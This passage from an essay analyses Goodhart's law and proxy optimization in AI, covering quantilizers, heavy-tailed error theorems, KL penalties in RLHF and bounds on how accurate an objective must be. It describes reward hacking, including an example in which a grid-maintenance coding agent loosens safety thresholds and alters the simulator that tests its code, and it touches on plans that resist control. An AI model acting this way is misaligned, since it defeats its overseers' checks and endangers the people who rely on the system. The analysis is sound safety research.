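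Worley and Manheim disagree about how small the errors must be. According to the replies defending the essay, AI will improve so fast that people will have no time to notice and correct a deviation, and so much that any deviation will become large. Under those conditions, a limit on the deviation has to hold however much pressure the system applies. The quantilizer's guarantee weakens as q shrinks, so it doesn't meet this requirement. A critic in the thread answers that intelligence may well level off short of unlimited optimization, in which case errors only have to be small enough for the systems that people build. Yet the two sides agree about what would happen with an accurate objective. Even according to one of the replies defending the essay, an accurate measure of how well an option met the target would remove the curse, since no error would be left to select for.

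### Which dangers an accurate objective removes

| Danger | With an accurate objective | Effect of searching further, given that objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that seize resources or resist control | Goes, since harmful plans rank low | Helps to find the rarer harmless plans |
| Siren and marketing worlds | Goes, if the options can't alter the standard | Makes a siren less likely to win |
| Programs with goals of their own | Goes only if the score covers behaviour in use as well as in training | Unclear |
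| Harm from running candidates | Remains | Raises the expected harm in proportion |
| Misuse by other people | Remains, and may get worse | Increases what the misuser can do |

The most common arguments against far-reaching search, about resources and about deceptive appearances, thus belong to the proxy view. They still have force, because they give reasons to expect errors on exactly the options that a strong search reaches. An engineer who has no answer to them should keep the search short. But an engineer may be able to answer them, which would not be possible if the danger were inherent in search.

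Of the remaining dangers, misuse depends on who controls the system, and a smaller q does little to prevent it when the misuser can change q. Harm from running candidates is the clearest case where the amount of search matters in itself. But a quantilizer that works by sampling also has to produce and rank candidates, so this harm is no reason to prefer it to a maximizer. At q = $10^{-12}$, it would need about a trillion candidates to expect one from the top fraction q, and if ranking them meant running them, it would run them all.

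## Theorems on when selecting by an imperfect score does harm

How much harm proxy errors do under strong selection is partly a mathematical question. Most of the theorems about it start from the same simple model. Write $V$ for an option's true value, $X$ for its proxy error and $U$ for its proxy score, so that

$$U=V+X.$$

A strong search returns options with very high scores. These options may have a high true value, a large error or some of each. Whether selecting by the score does harm depends on which of these becomes most likely as the search gets stricter.

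### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are worthless and the errors are normal, as in the previous section's example, it is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 3.2 with a thousand. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page for the effective altruism community, quotes the three-option case from the paper. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

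Critics of Worley's essay pointed out that disappointment isn't harm. The usual remedy for disappointment is to shrink each estimate towards what options of that kind are normally worth. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used one such method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a similar article a year later. If true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinking corrects the expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

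The ranking does go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a company has ten plans. Eight are routine and worth 1 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other two are novel plans that would each lose 5, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. All the estimates are unbiased. Someone who picks the plan with the highest estimate will pick a novel one about 47% of the time. The expected true value of their pick is −1.8, compared with −0.2 for a random pick.

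Yudkowsky gave the name "Goodhart's Curse" to the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, in which a search for high scores is also a search for places where the proxy is too high. A natural response is to make the system uncertain about its objective and wary of options it can't evaluate well. That would help the company above if it knew how noisy its estimates for novel plans were. If it believed the standard deviation of those estimates was 0.1, it would keep choosing novel plans. Yudkowsky raises a similar objection, that a search will also exploit mistakes in the system's estimate of its own uncertainty.

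### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that people tend to run together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs in the model above when the error is plain noise. Selecting options with high scores favors both true value and noise that happens to raise the score, so their true value is predictably lower than their score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. The effect is fairly harmless in their simple model with normal noise, because the selected options are still better than average.

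In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracked the true value on ordinary options, but the search moves to a region where the relationship is different. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the benefit of a dose $x$ of some fertilizer is $x-x^2/20$, and all past doses were between 0 and 2. A straight-line proxy, $U=x$, is off by at most 0.2 over that range. At a dose of 20, the benefit is 0 and the proxy is off by 20. At 30, the benefit is $-15$, a net harm, yet the proxy keeps rising with the dose. The other cause is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

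Averaging several independent measurements reduces noise, so it helps with the regressional mechanism. It would not help with the fertilizer, because every measurement of its proxy score would give the same wrong answer.

The remaining two mechanisms involve action. In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the relationship, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind, or a teacher raises a class's grades by altering them. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals exploit the measure. In the standard (possibly apocryphal) example, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A malevolent designer of siren worlds would also exploit the measure, but much more capably.

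### Normal errors: harder selection keeps helping

Suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with the true value, and the best guess at an option's true value is half its score.

If we keep only the top millionth of options by score, the cutoff is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, or a score of 6.7. The options we keep have an average score of 7.0, so their average true value is 3.5. Anyone who took the scores literally would be badly disappointed. Selecting by an exact proxy would have given an average true value of 4.95. But a true value 3.5 standard deviations above average is still extremely good, and keeping only the top billionth raises the average to 4.35.

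Selection keeps working because extreme values of a normal variable become rare so fast. An option could score 7 with a true value of 7 and no error, or with an error of 7 and no true value, but each of these is about 200,000 times less likely than a true value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5. Most options with very high scores therefore have a good deal of true value as well as error.

### Heavy-tailed errors: the benefit fades away

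Keep everything the same except for the shape of the error. Let its probability density be

$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},$$

which also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the proxy's correlation with the true value is still 0.71. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are far more common than under an exponential decline. Far out, doubling the size of an error makes it only about eight times rarer. For a normal error, going from 4 to 8 makes it about 50 billion times rarer.

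The table compares the mean true value of the selected options in the two cases. Each mean is also the expected true value of a quantilizer with q equal to the fraction kept.

| Fraction kept | Selection strength | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| 3% | 5.1 bits | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 2.38 | 0.53 |
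| One in a million | 20 bits | 3.50 | 0.05 |

With mild selection, the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better than the other. Its benefit peaks at a cutoff near the top 3 or 4% and almost disappears by the top millionth.

1. At a low threshold, options pass mainly because they are good and have a modest error. Most heavy-tailed errors are smaller than typical normal ones of the same variance, so the proxy works well here.
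2. As the threshold rises, good options run out faster than large errors do. A true value above 6 occurs about once in a billion options, while an error above 6 occurs about once in a thousand. Nearly everything that scores well above 6 therefore owes its score to an error.
3. An option with an enormous error needs no help from its true value. The top millionth starts at a score of about 60. An option with a true value of 2 needs an error of 58 to get there, and one with a true value of −2 needs an error of 62. The first is only about 22% likelier to have the error it needs. So the test barely distinguishes good options from bad ones, and their average drifts back to 0, which is what random choice would give.

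There is an exact formula behind the table. Let $t$ be the threshold. For a given error $x$, an option passes if its true value exceeds $t-x$, and a standard normal variable contributes $\int_{t-x}^{\infty}v\,\varphi(v)\,dv=\varphi(t-x)$ to the average above that point, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Averaging over all errors gives the density of the score at $t$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]=\frac{f_U(t)}{P(U>t)}.$$

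The right-hand side is the rate at which passing options drop out as the threshold rises. For normal errors, this rate keeps rising with the threshold. For errors with an exponential tail, it settles at a constant. For the heavy-tailed error above, it is close to $3/t$, which at $t=60$ gives the 0.05 in the table.

The average never falls below 0 in this model, however heavy the tail. A better option needs a smaller error to pass, so if errors are independent of true value, it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that covers both the normal and heavy-tailed cases, includes an exercise to show that selection can't do worse on average than random choice, given this independence.

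### What happens for other distributions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine several combinations of distributions for true value and error. If true value is bounded between 0 and 1 and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no difference, which they call weak Goodhart. With an average error of 0.1, for instance, the mean true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 and stays there. If the error follows a power law instead, the mean true value rises, falls sharply and returns to 0.5. During the fall, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, which they call strong Goodhart.

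When true value and error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail determines which options score highest. If the errors have a sufficiently lighter tail than the true values, a proxy works very well under extreme selection, because the highest-scoring options have exceptionally high true value.

They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.99, one shouldn't keep less than the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule seems too general, since in the heavy-tailed example above the correlation was only 0.71 and selection still helped down to the top 3 or 4%. The right cut-off depends on the distributions, which a correlation doesn't determine.

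Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results under broader conditions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, then as selection becomes stricter, the mean true value of the selected options approaches that of the base distribution. The paper's title calls this loss of all benefit "catastrophic", though it needn't involve a disaster. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the mean true value grows without limit.

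### Why a KL penalty doesn't fix it

Kwa and colleagues mainly study the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They proved that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, even a strong penalty may not keep the model away from extreme errors, because there are always policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model whose true value is no better than the base model's.

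The proof builds such a policy by moving a very small probability onto outputs with very high scores. Suppose that, under the heavy-tailed proxy above, the model produces outputs scoring over 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Those outputs average about 1,500, so the mean score rises by 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.17 nats. If the model instead produces outputs scoring over a million in one case out of 100,000, the mean score again rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With ever higher scores at ever lower probabilities, the gain stays the same while the divergence goes to zero, and the true value hardly changes because the model hardly changes. With normal errors, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 56 nats, and half of the gain would be a real improvement.

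Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an existence proof. Which policy a model ends up with depends on how training proceeds, and they think an ordinary penalty will more often let both the score and the divergence grow, possibly with real gains in true value. They are more worried about methods that cap the divergence at a fixed level. They also note that a bounded score prevents the problem, though bounding has its own drawback. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

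They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. Reward models are trained to score text as human raters would. They used these models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Nearly all of the score distributions looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that used their best find 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

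That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences of the length the researchers searched, and they measured scores rather than errors. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should keep rising as optimization gets stronger, yet experiments with reward models have found that it falls under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of true value.

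### When errors depend on true value

The most doubtful assumption in these theorems is that the score's error is independent of the true value. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that a skilled judge's opinion of a research proposal may be a good guide in ordinary cases but useless if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In that case, an example of extremal Goodhart, the judge's error doesn't behave like random noise.

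Light-tailed errors do not guarantee unlimited gains from selection if the errors can depend on true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed, and only options within one standard deviation of average have any error. That error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. At a high threshold, almost everything that passes is one of these middling options with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the mean true value. It should be 1, which is one standard deviation above average, because the best of the middling options need the smallest errors to pass. The counterexample still works, because the gain would have been unlimited with independent errors.

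Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. In one, true value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. At a high threshold $m$, the mean true value is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They assume that true value varies more than the error ($a>b$), which makes the formula positive, so selection helps without limit. Even so, the correlation between score and true value among the selected options goes to zero, a combination they call benign Goodhart. Without their assumption, selection can do harm. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the formula gives $-m/4$, so true value falls steadily as selection gets harder. But in that case the score is already negatively correlated with true value on ordinary options, and anyone who checked would notice. Jointly normal variables are unusually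 easy to test in this way because they have the same straight-line relationship in the tail as in the middle.

Their other case is much worse. True values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and poor options have larger errors than good ones. With one setting of the error tail, options that score above 100 have a mean true value of about 0.0001, so selection finds nearly the worst options available. Surprisingly, a lighter tail lowers that mean to about 0.000001, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a poor option. This is a single constructed example, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how often it does.

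El-Mhamdi and Hoang had constructed a more extreme case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the mean true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Checking the proxy's bias and variance separately for good, middling and bad options would not reveal the problem.

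The names for these outcomes are inconsistent enough to cause real confusion.

| Mean true value under ever harder selection | Example | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Independent normal errors | Benign (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| Rises, then levels off | Bounded true value, exponential errors | Weak (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |
| Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Independent errors with a much heavier tail than true value | Strong (El-Mhamdi and Hoang), catastrophic (Kwa and colleagues), weak (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
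| Falls to the worst possible level | Larger errors on worse options | Strong (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that changes its user's tastes. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much the user would come to want what they had already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The algorithm with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best one available had a true value of 56,539. They don't claim that this is compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows how a feedback loop, which deployed systems commonly have, can produce the kind of error that makes strong selection fail.

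### Is the harmful case the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) argues that the strong regime is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and no objective captures everything its designers want, so some proxy error is inevitable. Avoiding this harmful regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than true value, which is unlikely because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so the paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

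It's hard to dispute that error is inevitable, but its inevitability doesn't determine its size or shape. The condition on tails is too strict. If the error in the normal example has a standard deviation of 10, its tail is far thicker than that of true value. The top millionth then has a mean true value of 0.49, which is small for so much selection, but it is still positive and still rises with stronger selection. For independent errors, the theorem from Kwa and colleagues requires only that the error's tail be lighter than any exponential.

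The number of neglected dimensions doesn't settle the matter either. The total of many small, independent omissions tends towards a normal distribution, the benign case, if they add up, but towards a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution if they multiply. Maier and colleagues don't establish which case applies to an AI system's objective. They acknowledge that the results they rely on cover specific families of distributions and that the error's tail is inaccessible, which counts against confidence in either direction. The only measurements of reward models described above suggest light tails, but the errors are probably dependent.

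So selecting harder by an imperfect score can do harm, but the evidence doesn't show that this is the default. The case for a limit doesn't depend on its being the default, since a moderate chance of ruin may be reason enough to stop early. But if nobody can locate the point where harm begins, we can't know whether a given limit is low enough to be safe.

### Strength, error and what testing can reveal

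In these models, the outcome depends on the proxy's errors as well as on the strength of selection. Twenty bits of selection give a mean true value of 4.95 with an exact proxy, 3.50 with normal errors and 0.05 with heavy-tailed ones. This favours the proxy view, but partly because of how the models are built. They represent search as a filter on finished options, which leaves out any harm from running candidates, and nothing can go wrong in them when the proxy is exact ($X=0$). A defender of the strength view could fairly reply that the theorems exclude by assumption the dangers that would remain even with an accurate objective.

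The defender can also point out that strength makes a tolerable error ruinous. The heavy-tailed proxy was the better of the two at 3.3 bits, and only further search made it worthless. The designers may also be unable to tell that they have such a proxy. Suppose that 9,999 options in 10,000 have normal errors, and the other has an error drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution above. A test of 1,000 ordinary options has a 90% chance of including none of the rare kind, and if one did appear, its error would usually look unremarkable. Even quite a strong search would seem to confirm that the proxy is sound, because the mean true value is about 3.3 in the top millionth of options by score, but it falls to 0.11 in the top billionth.

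Ordinary samples can't rule this out, so confidence in a strong search has to come from other knowledge about the errors, such as a reason they can't exceed a certain size. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions formal proofs as a case where a very good option may be easy to check. Without such knowledge, mild optimization gives up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss. In the table's example, a designer who stops at the top 10% gets about 1.25 with either kind of error. Going on to the top millionth would add 2.3 if the errors are normal and lose 1.2 if they are heavy-tailed.

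## How accurate an objective must be as the optimizer grows more capable

The theorems so far describe the effect of selecting on a proxy with given errors. A designer usually starts instead with an optimizer of a given strength and needs to know how accurate the objective must be before it is safe to switch the optimizer on.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's designers can't write down everything they care about, so the proxy objective they give it counts only some of the attributes. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

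Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the two in the proxy start at 2 each, the two omitted ones start at 6 each, and the system treats the attributes within each pair alike.

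| Stage | Measured attributes (each) | Omitted attributes (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide until the true value reaches 20. Designers would have no reason to complain about a system too weak to optimize past that point, but a stronger system with the same proxy leaves them worse off than when they started.

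Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute further and spending the freed resources on a measured one.

The lowest level might still be tolerable, so the main theorem adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than any given level. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits something eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

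A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this result was less surprising than it looks. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. The reviewer also thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better.

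### When an omission makes things worse

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, and resources are limited so that $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimizing it leads to a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty.

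Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A world that starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with 2 of each rises slightly from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one world is harmed and the other benefits. The total also depends on how low beauty can go. If it could fall to −10, the system would give up ten more units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness, and the total would be −5.7.

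The compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a limit on how bad things can get. Neth points out that optimizing a proxy can obviously do harm even with such a limit.

He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best by the true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
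- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

Minimal Balance holds from either starting point in the example, while Actual Balance holds only from the better one.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the earlier theorem already implies that every omitted feature falls to its minimum. But designers can check the condition by asking, for each feature they left out, whether having as little of it as possible would be worse than the present. For breathable air, it clearly would be. Neither condition specifies how soon the harm arrives, and Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run.

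A proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Neth treats this as a different kind of proxy, and it can be much less harmful. If the recommender's designers counted all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement quality 10% too much weight and the other two 10% too little, full optimization would end at a true value of 19.9 out of a possible 20. That is a loss of 0.1, compared with 5.9 when two attributes are ignored. An objective for a strong optimizer therefore doesn't have to be exact, but it can't safely leave out something important.

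### Correcting the proxy along the way

One solution Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender example, the measured attributes start with a sensitivity of 0.25 and the omitted ones with 0.083, so shifting resources to the measured ones helps. When every attribute reaches 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the designers always pick the most and least sensitive attributes for the next proxy, and the system keeps all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

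Neth and one of the conference reviewers both object that designers who could calculate all those sensitivities would already know the true value and wouldn't need a proxy. The reviewer adds that keeping everything else constant can itself be harmful. If a growing tree isn't part of the proxy, the system has to keep cutting it back to its original height.

Neth suggests a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People run the system on the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, though this may be hard to tell if the damage is delayed or something unrelated is also making things worse. The method also works only if the system lets people switch it off and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Both conditions are harder to meet with a more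 capable system.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure an objective's accuracy by how much information it carries about what its designers want, which is less crude than counting the attributes it omits. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses whatever policy earns the highest expected proxy score. The true value of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

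Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes acts more or less at random. A humanoid robot in this condition falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The contemporary value is the best expected true value that such an agent can achieve. The primordial value is what a fully capable agent achieves, on average, when it optimizes an objective unrelated to its designers' wishes. They expect the primordial value to be far lower, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

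A catastrophe is then any performance below a threshold $T$ that lies between the two values. This definition is broad. If leaving the machine off is worth 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an outcome worth 0.49 counts as a catastrophe. The model also assumes that the gap between the two values is large, although the power-seeking theorems discussed earlier give this assumption some support.

Write $V$ for the true value and $U$ for the proxy, as before. Let $b$ be the primordial value plus half of the standard deviation of the true value when the agent optimizes an unrelated objective. Let $a$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the average probability, over the environments that might turn out to be real, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about. If an objective is good enough to keep expected true value at or above $T$, then

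$$I(U;V)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{a}\left[T\log_2\frac{T}{b}+(1-T)\log_2\frac{1-T}{1-b}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true value. The designers must supply at least that many, whether they write rules, rate examples or draft a constitution. Training may then lose some of this information, as Maier and colleagues warn.

A toy case shows where the formula comes from.

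1. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, with a true value of 1, and the rest are worth 0. Knowing whether one outcome is safe gives no information about any other.
2. Sort all the outcomes at random into a million lists. The environment will make exactly one list attainable, so each outcome has an attainability of one in a million.
3. The designers have to fix the objective before anyone knows which list it will be. The agent then finds out and picks the outcome on that list with the highest proxy score.
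4. The proxy therefore needs a safe outcome at the top of most of the lists. Pointing to a safe outcome on one list takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Being right only half the time takes at least 2.3 bits.
5. Nothing the designers convey about one list helps with another, so the bits add up across all million lists.

A simple policy can still be fairly safe in this case. Marklund and colleagues assume that policies lead to safe outcomes more often than outcomes chosen at random would be safe. If 60% of policies lead to safe outcomes, an agent that picks a policy blindly has a 60% chance of a safe outcome, while one that expertly maximizes a meaningless score has a 1% chance.

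With $T=0.5$, $b=0.01$ and $a=10^{-6}$, the bracketed term in the formula is 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than the plain text of most novels.

### What would make the requirement prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. The minimum of 290 kilobytes clearly isn't prohibitive. A safe objective might need more than that, but the theorem supports their conclusion only if at least one number in it is far more extreme than the values used here.

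Attainability matters much more than the size of $b$. Making $b$ smaller barely helps, because it enters through a logarithm. Reducing it ten-thousandfold, to $10^{-6}$, raises the bracket only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information ($T=0.5$, $b=0.01$) |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
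| One in a quadrillion | 290 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An outcome is everything the agent will ever observe, including prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions in case the agent can't attain the first ones.

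The terabytes don't follow from the theorem, which measures the information needed to single out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Designers who want the lights to stay on, for example, don't have to specify every line of the logs. Singling out a safe outcome would take a terabyte at $T=0.5$ only if $b$ were around $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

They can leave out the logs because they can generalize. The theorem rules out generalization by treating the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so learning that a blackout in January is bad gives no information about a blackout in February. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same value within a group and independent values across groups. The formula stays the same, but $a$ is now the attainability of the most attainable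 group.

They argue that this may not help much, since a group might be no more attainable than a single outcome. That is true if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But suppose each outcome in a group is independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, and the group contains ten million outcomes. The agent can then reach at least one of them in 99.995% of environments, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. A defender of the theorem can reply that knowing which outcomes belong together is already a large part of knowing what people value, and the second theorem takes that knowledge as given.

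Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of what is attainable. But people's wishes are mostly about the world they live in, and designers can concentrate on outcomes that are likely to be possible.

The assumption that the designers fix the objective in advance matters even more. If they could wait until the agent had found out which list was attainable, they would need to identify a safe outcome only on that list, not on the other 999,999. That would take at most about 6.6 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend learning what people want continually while the system operates, but they leave open when this would be enough. The designers would have to recognize a safe outcome when the agent proposes it, before the agent acts. Siren worlds make it doubtful that they could recognize one.

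The theorems cover only objectives that score outcomes. In the grid example, the agent is rewarded for reducing outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. An objective that also scored actions could forbid changes to the simulator regardless of their results, and a system that imitates human engineers would rarely make them. But Marklund and colleagues think the promise of highly capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this requires rewarding outcomes. They add that developers can usually patch a known failure, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

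So the theorem identifies a real difficulty for one kind of system, a very capable maximizer with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. It doesn't show that the difficulty is insurmountable even for such a system, because that depends on how far values generalize, which nobody has measured.

### A little optimization beats none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from the best policies available to an ignorant agent and can depart from them, subject to a penalty for KL divergence. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the proxy relative to the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ means harder optimization, the opposite of its role in Gans's example.

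The theorem is that, however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ let the system do better than the contemporary value. The only other requirement is that some starting policies are sometimes better than others.

The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely noise, $U=\eta V+\text{noise}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the expected true value initially grows at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Because this rate is positive, a small enough amount of optimization must increase the expected true value.

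Optimizing the proxy may not help much. If two equally likely starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With $\eta=0.01$, the initial rate of gain is 0.0001 per unit of $\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 gains roughly 0.00001. The theorem proves that a benefit exists, but it doesn't establish a minimum size for that benefit or the point where further optimization starts to do harm. It also concerns a proxy built for the proof, so it guarantees nothing about the proxy a designer has. Optimizing a proxy that ranked the two policies in the wrong order would do harm from the start.

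This modestly supports the case for mild optimization. It counters the suspicion that a poor objective is always worse than none, but does not address the objection that mild optimizers achieve too little.

### Whether there is a true value to match

Everything above assumes that people have a true value for the proxy to approximate. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this, and Kaj_Sotala (2020) reposted the argument for discussion in *nostalgebraist*. In the replies, the researcher Abram Demski explained that anyone who writes down a "true goal" next to a proxy has probably just written down two proxies, one better than the other. Better versions can follow, but there may be no final one. In that case, nostalgebraist advises proceeding gradually through the outcomes in between instead of trying to jump straight to the best one.

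One reader objected that a goal can be definite even if nobody can measure it. For example, someone who gives money to a COVID-19 charity wants fewer infections, achieved by acceptable means, and the official case count is only a proxy for that. Kaj_Sotala replied that fewer infections is probably also a proxy, for something like preventing deaths or helping society, and that tracing these proxies back far enough is likely to lead to a goal that isn't well defined. Both can be right, since the number of infections is a definite quantity even if the reason for caring about it is vague.

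David Manheim gave the example of a child in a candy store who has one dollar and wants everything. No way of choosing will make the child happy, because their desires conflict. He would not blame this on a bad proxy.

Charlie Steiner, who has written about how AI systems might learn human values, thinks the problem lies in how a system interprets people. A system that infers values from behaviour needs a model of people that separates what they want from the mistakes they make. There is no single correct model, and different reasonable ones yield different values. People also have preferences about how others should interpret them, and a system could respect or ignore those preferences.

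Much of the case against careless proxies holds despite these doubts, because neither Actual Balance nor Minimal Balance requires a unique number for how good the world is. Neth shows that Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, which can have gaps, and that Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states.

Where people have no single true value, we can still call an objective accurate in a weaker sense if the options that the search returns are good on every reasonable reading of what people want. A blackout is bad on every such reading, so an objective that favours blackouts is wrong. But Steiner asks how good it would be for a person to undergo destructive uploading, in which their brain is destroyed by scanning it so that a computer can run a copy. The answer may differ between reasonable readings, and one person's answer might depend on the order in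 which they had read certain books. No amount of engineering can make an objective accurate about such an option, because there is no definite value for it to match.

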